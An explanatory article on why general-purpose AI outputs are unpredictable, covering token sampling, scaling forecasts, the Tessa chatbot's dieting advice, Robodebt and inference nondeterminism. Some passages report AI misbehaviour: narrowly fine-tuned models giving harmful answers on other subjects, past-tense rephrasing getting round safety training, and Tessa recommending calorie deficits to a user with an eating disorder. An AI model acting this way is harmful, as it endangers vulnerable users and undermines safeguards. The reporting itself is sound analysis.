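# Why the outputs of general-purpose AI are hard to predict, and the harms that follow

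## Written rules and learned probabilities

General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that handle many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not plan for. The same product can draft letters, answer medical questions, write software and recommend shoes. Most of these products use a language model, a neural network (a very large web of simple calculating units) that developers have trained to predict the next piece of a text. Older chatbots and most ordinary software are instead rule-based systems, which means that people wrote their conditions and replies in advance.

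A company that uses a language model to answer customers has not written or read the answers they will get. Some of the answers are false, and some steer customers toward purchases that serve the seller better than the buyer. Rule-based systems also do harm, and companies sometimes order the steering themselves, so comparing the two kinds of program takes some care. The comparison starts with how each produces an answer.

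### A refund bot with three rules

Suppose an online shoe shop wants a chatbot for refunds. The bot can look up the customer's order, and a programmer writes three rules, which the program tries from the top:

1. If the message contains "refund" and the order is at most 30 days old, reply: "You can return this order for a full refund."
2. If the message contains "refund" and the order is older than that, reply: "The refund period for this order has ended."
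3. If the message contains "exchange", reply: "You can exchange shoes within 60 days."

A customer who asks for a refund on day 12 gets the first reply, and one who asks on day 45 gets the second. Anyone with the rules and the order date can work out the reply on paper. A message such as "my left shoe squeaks" matches none of the rules, so programmers add a fallback reply for such cases. The chatbot builder Dialogflow supplies one automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Default intents*: "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?"

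The bot can still be wrong. If a customer on day 12 writes "I don't want a refund, I want to exchange these", the bot replies only about refunds because the message contains the word "refund". But the programmer can trace the bad reply to rule 1 within a minute, and knows that everyone who used the word in their first 30 days got the same reply.

Commercial scripted bots match messages more loosely than this. Dialogflow compares a message with example phrases from the developer, and a message that only resembles one of them can trigger the wrong reply. In Google Cloud's example, a room-booking service has the phrase "I'd like to book a room", and a customer wants to buy a book about rooms. The developer can list the customer's sentence as a negative example. The reply still comes from a written list, unless the developer has turned on the option, described in Google Cloud's *Generative fallback*,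 to pass unmatched messages to a language model. One chatbot can therefore contain both kinds of program, and a customer may be unable to tell which one answered.

### How a language model writes a reply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that language models learn to do tasks from data, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. A model has no list of replies to draw on, and stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's units.

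Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic that turns those weights into text. The program first cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. The network then computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a token $i$ with score $z_i$,

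$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Finally the program picks a token. It usually does this by sampling, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. The longest piece gets the most hits, but any piece can get one. At temperature zero the program skips the dart and takes the most probable token. Either way it adds the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

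The scores are first shaped during pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so it is about 0.4 for a probability of 66.5% and about 2.4 for 9%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't check whether statements are true. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct", which is one reason models invent facts.

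A pretrained network can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust its weights further in post-training. They use examples of good answers and scores, called reward signals, that make higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, for tasks with verifiable answers such as mathematics, from automatic checks. The network has no separate part for refunds where someone could correct the refund policy.

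The shop states its policy in a system prompt, which contains plain-language instructions that a company places before the customer's message, such as "Never offer refunds after 30 days." The refund bot checks the 30-day limit as a condition in its program, while the language model processes the sentence as more text. The sentence shifts the token scores, usually a long way in the intended direction, but softmax still gives every token a probability above zero.

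### Three tokens and a thousand customers

Say the shop has replaced its bot with a language model. A customer asks for a refund on day 45, and the model's reply so far is "After 45 days we can still". For simplicity, suppose there are only three possible next tokens: "exchange" with a score of 2, "repair" with 1 and "refund" with 0. At that point, the shop offers exchanges and repairs but not refunds.

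At temperature 1 the formula raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. At temperature 0.5 it doubles the scores first, which widens the gaps between them.

| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exchange | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| repair | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| refund | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

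If 1,000 customers reach this point at temperature 1, about 90 of them will read that they can have a refund. At temperature 0.5, about 16 will. The shop may well miss this in testing, because someone who tries the question ten times at temperature 1 has a 39% chance of never seeing the wrong answer. Once "refund" appears, the network computes its next scores from a text that contains that word, so the rest of the reply will probably explain how to claim the refund.

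Many products trim the list of candidates before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. The threshold, which customers do not see, is typically between 90% and 95%. Here "exchange" and "repair" together make 91%, so a threshold of 90% would remove "refund". A threshold of 95% would keep it, and all 90 customers would still get the false promise.

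Temperature zero would also remove the error, but only because the right token had the highest score. If "refund" had scored 3, all 1,000 customers would have got the wrong answer. A low temperature makes answers more uniform, but their accuracy depends on the scores. Developers also have less control over temperature than they used to. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. According to Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI products, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5 models accept a temperature setting only when their step-by-step reasoning is switched off.

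### Three senses of "hard to predict"

People who call these systems unpredictable may mean that the same question can get different answers on repeated runs, that nobody can work out the answer to an untested question without running the model, or that a change to the training or the instructions can alter behaviour nobody was checking. A system can have one of these problems without the others, and rule-based programs can have them too.

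Variation between runs comes mostly from sampling, though small numerical differences in the computation can cause it even at temperature zero. A rule-based program gives the same reply to the same message and order data unless its author included a random choice. Dialogflow's fallback reply, for example, comes with several wordings, but the author can read all of them beforehand.

Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same question, its answers to untested questions would still be hard to predict. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that engineers trust a device because they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with, and they use tests to confirm it. The only full theory of a neural network is the list of its billions of weights, and the only way to learn from that list what the network will do with an input is to run it on that input. A passed test therefore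 shows that the network works in that one case "and nothing more".

Worden's own example is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin, with no neural network involved. Although it passes 120 tests, nobody should trust its next answer, because the checked entries have no connection to the rest. A large rule-based program can end up in the same state after years of additions, when its rules no longer follow any plan a person could state. A user can still check the table's entry for 37 times 54, but a single weight in a language model has no comparable meaning to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

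Test results can help estimate how likely a model is to answer a new question correctly, so "nothing more" is too strong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used 18 scoring guides to rate the demands that test questions make. From those ratings they could forecast with good accuracy whether a given model would get a new question right, even on kinds of test not used to build the forecast. But Worden's argument does rule out a guarantee. The shop may learn that its chatbot answers most refund questions correctly and still not know which phrasings will make it fail, and those phrasings can look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training.

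Programmers are used to changes having side effects. Suppose the shop adds a rule at the top of its refund bot that sends the parcel-tracking link whenever a message contains "late". A customer who asks "Am I too late for a refund?" then gets a tracking link. Large rule-based programs often break this way, but programmers can find the added line by comparing the old and new versions. Further training of a language model slightly changes a great many weights that the model also uses for every other task, so comparing versions doesn't turn up a single added line.

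Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In the best-known demonstration, researchers trained models further to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave harmful answers on other subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on a large scale. The effect reappeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently when the researchers reran the training with different random starting points. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. With medical training data in place of code, stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Standard tests can miss such side effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites models that researchers had trained to sound warm, whose error rates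 rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on subjects such as conspiracy theories and medical advice while their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

### What developers can forecast before training

Making a model larger also changes its training, and for years this was the main change developers made. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that overall loss fell along a smooth curve as developers added data, computing power and weights, so a company could calculate a bigger model's loss in advance. Particular abilities followed no such curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion managed 8% and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. The paper compares this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier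 to forecast than a given day. Addition makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model's ability to add can change abruptly while its average loss barely changes.

Later work has added detail to this account without overturning it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Some, but not all, sudden jumps disappear when researchers use a finer measure than right or wrong. Experimental details also matter. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one research group's models and an up-and-down curve in another's.

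Models' abilities after pretraining are more predictable than those figures suggest. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. Post-training then makes their abilities diverge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to studies in which models with similar amounts of pretraining computation performed very differently.

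The most recent advance addresses a case that looked hopeless in 2022, in which small models score zero and leave no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave the small models help, such as part of a worked solution, so that they scored above zero. They fitted one curve relating score to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no help. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, they forecast a large model's score of 25.9% on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points. The standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

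This is real progress on Ganguli and colleagues' problem, but it forecasts an average score on a test that someone thought to write and that has known answers. It is little help to a shop that wants to know what its chatbot will write to a customer with a squeaking shoe.

### Why open-ended output leaves more room for surprise

The refund bot has four possible replies, counting the fallback, and the shop's lawyer can read them all in a few minutes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has $50{,}000^{100}$, or roughly $10^{470}$, possible sequences of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a person could review.

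Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generalise this argument in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*. They define a system's degrees of freedom in output as the largest number of values that can vary independently in its answer to a given input. This number is small and fixed for a spam filter or a rule-based chatbot. For a search engine, or a program that summarises an article by copying its key sentences, it depends on the size of the input. For general-purpose AI it is very high, and nobody can fix it in advance. They trace many of the newer risks, including invented facts and insults, to this.

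One of their examples is a Hungarian sentence about a doctor, with a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she". A rule-based translator produces "He/She is a doctor" because someone wrote a rule for that pronoun. A neural translator produces "He is a doctor", following a pattern it learned from its training text. Another example compares two programs that summarize a report on two contestants. The program that copies sentences from the report can only repeat what the report contained. The one that writes its own summary adds that the contestant with the glowing complexion had a strong chance "as expected", an opinion that isn't in the report. A careless rule-writer could also have put "he" in the translation rule, but a reviewer could then have found the error by reading the rule.

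Predictability depends on more than the number of possible outputs. A program that repeats whatever a user types can output any text, yet it is easy to predict, while a coin toss has only two outcomes and nobody can predict the next one. The range of outputs determines how many different things can go wrong, and the probabilities determine how often they do. A system with few possible outputs can still do harm. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending, produces little more than a number. Yet among people who did not go on to reoffend, it wrongly flagged Black defendants at 1.92 times the rate for white defendants.

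Ganguli and colleagues used COMPAS to illustrate how open-ended input makes a model's outputs harder to predict. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants and asked them who would reoffend, a task the researchers considered unsuitable for such models. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the descriptions included race, its ratio of false alarms was 2.21, worse than that of COMPAS. The model already had this ability and bias before anyone tested for them, so its developers could have released it without learning of either.

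A company can remove this freedom by limiting the model to choosing among prewritten replies. The lawyer can then read every reply, but customers whose problems the replies don't cover, like the one with the squeaking shoe, will again get "I didn't get that."

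## Tessa, the scripted chatbot that was given generated answers

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, at first only chose from replies that people had written. In 2022 the company that ran it added a feature that composed new answers, and in May 2023 users found Tessa recommending a daily calorie deficit. Its name and purpose had stayed the same, so the case comes close to a before-and-after experiment on scripted and generated answers.

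### The script and its trial

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, provided the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a course of eight conversations for women aged 18 to 30, on subjects such as exercise and critical comments about one's body. Tessa asked a question, the user typed an answer, and Tessa sent the next prewritten message.

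The team then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either Tessa or a waiting list. Worries about weight and shape fell about 0.2 standard deviations further in the Tessa group at both three and six months, which researchers usually count as a small effect. The odds of still being free of an eating disorder at six months were 2.13 times as high with Tessa (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety changed no more than they did in the waiting-list group. Because that group had no program during those months, the trial can't separate the effect of Tessa's content from the effect of having any program to follow.

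Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the work, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails". The script limited what Tessa could send but not when it could send it, and the team had already seen it send otherwise harmless sentences at moments when they could do harm.

### Praise for "Don't eat"

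From December 2019 to May 2020, Chan and colleagues read Tessa's conversations every month, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Many of the bad replies were scripted messages that Tessa sent after a question no matter what the user had typed. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa's next message told the user to "pat yourself on the back" for the hard work. Another user remembered feeling best about their body "when I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa replied that it was awesome that the user could recognise a moment of confidence.

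Keyword triggers caused other problems. When asked how to handle negative talk about bodies, one user sensibly answered that such conversations were only "hurting myself". The phrase set off a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The exchange then looped for ten more lines until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left.

The repairs were mostly ordinary editing. Chan and colleagues replaced the praise with a neutral line thanking the user for thinking about the question, though they admit that the new reply still did not address the plan not to eat. They also switched off keywords that the course did not need. After many such changes, they checked another 26,305 lines of user comments from March 10, 2020 onward and found only a few minor errors. All this reading took at most 60 hours over six months, and each rewrite corrected the reply for every later user.

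One repair did use a little AI. X2AI's software sorted comments into positive, negative and unsure, so that the script could hold a different reply for each. For this reason Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, dispute that Tessa was ever truly rule-based. They cite a user who wrote of having no friends or achievements and got the answer "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" That is weak evidence, because Chan and colleagues blame the answer on a single standard reply and list the sorting software among the remedies. The sorting did go wrong elsewhere, as when Tessa took "No, sorry" as a yes and congratulated the user on accepting a challenge. Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid, but even when the software chose the wrong reply, a person had written that reply and could rewrite it.

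### The upgrade and the dieting advice

According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not already have one. Later that year, Cass added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa had previously answered many questions with a scripted line such as "I don't have an answer to that yet." Now it generated answers that were not on the written list the trial had tested.

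The trial therefore provided no evidence about the new feature. Sharp and colleagues warn that results for a rule-based chatbot may not apply to an AI one, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after a software upgrade. A 2025 commentary, *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, cites an AI chatbot suspended in 2023, evidently Tessa, as proof that flaws can occur even after validation in randomised trials, but the trial had validated only the scripted version.

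In late May 2023, news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa prompted many people to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Maxwell asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and the reply mentioned "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for more, Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested measuring body fat with calipers, even after Maxwell had mentioned having an eating disorder, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*.

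A NEDA vice president first called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then apologised after seeing screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried Tessa and got similar advice (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). On May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA the screenshots, it announced that it had taken Tessa down.

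Much of this is ordinary dieting advice, and Maxwell had heard similar advice from Weight Watchers at age ten. That may be why Cass's safeguards didn't block it. Michiel Rauws, the company's chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal that the feature used only authoritative sources and added disclaimers, in this case a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. Restricting a model to reputable sources can keep out quackery, but those sources contain plenty of weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

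### Who approved the change, and how many people saw the advice

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the organisation about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Press reports quote both but not the contract. Both could be right if the contract let Cass upgrade its software without asking NEDA, though this is a guess.

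Some evidence supports NEDA's claim that it did not know Tessa was giving generated answers. Even after the shutdown, Thompson described Tessa as a closed system in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023): "If you asked or said, x, it would reply y." But Rauws told Michigan Public that earlier in 2023 NEDA had reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines, and that Cass had dealt with it. NEDA could have reported the answer without knowing how Tessa had produced it. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant.

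They also disagreed about a complaint from October 2022, when Tessa advised the head of another eating-disorder charity to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with healthy ones. Rauws said the words were part of the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said the original team had not written them. If Rauws is right, someone had put diet advice into the script, and the promise that Tessa could not give inappropriate answers depended on who was allowed to edit that script.

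Nobody outside the two organisations can say how many people saw the dieting advice. Thompson told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa, but gave the figure as 5,289 in VentureBeat's *eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*. Thompson also said that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, had been "off messaging". It is unclear who counted them, what qualified as off messaging, and whether the count covered all the months since the upgrade. One conversation like Maxwell's could account for several of them. Thompson partly blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa", but Maxwell had opened with a question that anyone visiting the site might ask. The people known to have received the advice were testing the chatbot, so it is also unknown whether the advice harmed anyone who came for help.

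### Robodebt, a fixed rule that was wrong for hundreds of thousands

Tessa's script did little known damage, but other written rules have done a great deal. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual employment income from tax records and averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the reported income was correct or face a demand for repayment.

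Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a student benefit. They truthfully report no income for the 13 fortnights on the benefit. The system divides 26,000 by 26 and calculates 1,000 dollars of unreported income for each of those fortnights. Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

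The assumption of steady income was wrong for nearly everyone it was applied to. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the official inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on unemployment benefits had a stable income across the year. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million. People who objected to the settlement described hardship, anxiety and shame, and one mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand.

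The same arithmetic had produced all these debts, so the government could search its records for them, cancel them and promise refunds. Tessa's bad answers shared no feature to search for, so someone would have to read and judge each message to find them.

Robodebt's error was easy to trace, but the government took years to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, yet the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had misled the national ombudsman in 2017. The ombudsman cleared the scheme that April, and it ran for two more years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government open the rules behind its automated decisions to independent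 experts, who could have spotted Robodebt's error in minutes if they had seen its rule.

In June 2026 a judge approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation for about 125,000 people, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

### Tessa as an experiment

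The upgrade is the most likely cause of the dieting advice. Judging by the transcripts that Chan and colleagues published, the original script would probably have answered Maxwell's questions by apologizing or returning to the course. Those replies would have been unhelpful, but the script contained no calorie targets.

It is harder to show that the upgraded Tessa failed more often. Chan and colleagues found a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments, and NEDA counted about 25 bad messages in 25,000. The two rates look similar, but different people counted the errors by different standards. Many users in 2023 were also deliberately asking about weight loss, while the trial had enrolled women at risk of an eating disorder and the course had screened out people who already had one. The researchers had read the transcripts every month, and it is unclear whether anyone continued to do so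 after the launch.

A specialist who tested the new feature for an afternoon would probably have found the failure beforehand, since Maxwell reached it with a few plain questions and Conason soon reproduced it. But if NEDA's account is right, nobody there knew there was a new feature to test. Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content, but they could revalidate only the script.

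A trial can still measure whether a generative chatbot helps people on average. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on both Tessa studies, later led a trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, with 210 people, some of them at high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among people using Therabot than among those on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, nevertheless said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously in mental health". Fitzsimmons-Craft has continued to study scripted chatbots. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025) lists her as the lead investigator of a new prevention study for 400 adolescents,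 using a rule-based chatbot.

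## The same question asked a thousand times

After Sharon Maxwell reported Tessa's dieting advice, Alexis Conason asked the chatbot similar questions and got similar answers. With a language model this kind of check can fail, because a second person who types the same words may get a different reply. Answers to the same question usually still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which removes the randomness of sampling.

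In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

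Both statements are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but one different word can change everything that follows. The 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later in the text.

### Why the order of addition matters

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 makes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Sums that are equal on paper can therefore come out differently, as in Thinking Machines Lab's extreme example:

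$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The number $10^{20}$ is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. Writing the exact sum of $10^{20}$ and 0.1 takes 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the computer rounds the sum back to $10^{20}$. Subtracting $10^{20}$ then leaves zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The researchers also added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

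A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, which introduces many small rounding errors. These errors alone can't explain the 80 answers, because a computer that always added the numbers in the same order would make the same errors every time.

### How other customers' requests change an answer

A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give exactly the same answers. Language models usually run on graphics chips, which have many processors working at once. The routines that compute a model's answers normally add the processors' results in an order fixed in advance, though some other programs add them in order of arrival. Many engineers blamed varying answers on the chip adding results as they arrived, since the processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by repeating one large matrix multiplication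 1,000 times on such a chip, and every result was identical to the last digit.

A server saves time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with how busy the service is. The software divides the work in whichever way is fastest for that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, one processor computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the software adds the two results. In a batch of four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right.

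Suppose the four numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits. When the request runs alone, the first processor adds 1,000 and 4 to get 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second adds 4 and 4 to get 8. Together they make 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In the batch of four, the processor adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, and each sum rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. The same request therefore produces a different number when the server is busier, even though no other customer's text has entered it.

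The differences in a real model are usually tiny, and at temperature zero they change the output only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, as they must have been at the first word of Feynman's birthplace. Other kinds of chip have the same problem, because their software also adapts to batch size.

Caching, like batching, can change the answer to a repeated request. A server that caches stores its calculations for the beginning of a text and reuses them when the same beginning comes up again. This saves a lot of money, especially with agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as filling in web forms and that resend their whole history at every step. But reusing stored results can also change the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer*, a September 2026 paper, describes tests on 80 agent tasks, with temperature zero and only one request at a time. With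 caching off, repeated runs matched in every token. With caching on, a small Qwen model took a different path from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 82.5% when the model's weights had been rounded to four bits, a common way to fit a model onto a cheaper machine. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

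### The cost of repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After its researchers rewrote the routines that add up long lists, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller Qwen3 model, with 8 billion weights. The standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. Their first version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

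Other developers quickly adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced later the same month that SGLang, a popular program for running language models, had added the new routines. vLLM, another such program, offers them as an optional mode that may reduce performance, according to its page *batch invariance*.

The slowdown can be much worse on a busy server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for a repeatable answer cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, because every other request had to use the slower routines too. The paper suggests that this is why operators use repeatable mode mainly for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order routines lengthened one step of a large Qwen3 model from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. With their own system, the step took 32.6 milliseconds. The system keeps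 most of the fast routines, processes each new prompt separately, and fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the software always divides the sums the same way. They promise identical answers only on the same hardware and software, so an upgrade can still change the answers.

A model can give repeatable answers even at temperatures above zero. A computer's random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, fixing the seed removes the variation from sampling, and fixed-order arithmetic removes the variation from batches. A developer who used both could replay a customer's conversation exactly to investigate a complaint, though the replay would not show which weights were responsible for the answer.

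### Stable answers that are wrong

Fixed-order software also makes wrong answers repeatable, including the shop chatbot's false promise of a refund. A repeatable error is easier to catch in testing if someone tests the question that produces it.

Scores on some tests hardly vary, even with ordinary software. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 993 exam questions about Scrum, a method for organising software teams. Each model answered the full set five times with each of three styles of prompt, at default settings. All three models beat the exam's pass mark of 85%, and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.1 to 0.58 percentage points.

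However, a model's total score can stay stable while its individual answers change. If a model effectively tossed a coin on 100 of the 993 questions in every run, the standard deviation of its score would be only about half a point. GPT-5 mini's highest standard deviation, 0.58 points, is large enough to be consistent with that much randomness, while Gemini 3 Flash's lowest, 0.1 points, is consistent with very little.

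Some of the errors were stable. One question asked whether the statement "the Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal" is true. The backlog is the team's list of work, and Scrum's rules require the commitment, so the word "might" makes the statement false according to the answer key. All three models answered "true" with every style of prompt. The question is pedantic, but Vilar and colleagues found the same weakness with "main", another small word that reversed the correct answer.

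Asking a second model may not reveal an error that the first one makes every time, either. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different companies scored close to the maximum but gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because they were trained on overlapping text.

Results on longer tasks can be far less stable. *Beyond accuracy*, published in July 2026, compared twelve models on automating medical assessments, with three runs each. Several models were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. Anyone who tested these models only once might have ranked them among the best.

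### Typos, paraphrases and stray quotation marks

Fixed-order arithmetic makes answers repeatable only when the question is exactly the same. If a customer adds a comma, the network receives a different text and computes different scores. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to choose 20 genes from the same experimental data. Repeated runs with the same instructions produced highly stable lists, but for some models, two similar prompts produced lists with few genes in common. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may have been justified.

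In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tried to alter questions without changing the correct answers. They added typos and extra spaces, merged or split words, put prompts in quotation marks and had another AI model paraphrase them. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked still contained all the crucial information. The team then tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice tests.

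The most harmful change to spelling or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The open models lost 7 to 9 points, so the larger commercial models had little advantage. Stray characters around the prompt lowered the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points but Claude's by only 1.9. Paraphrases did much less damage, lowering Claude's score by 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2, though GPT-5 lost 5.7.

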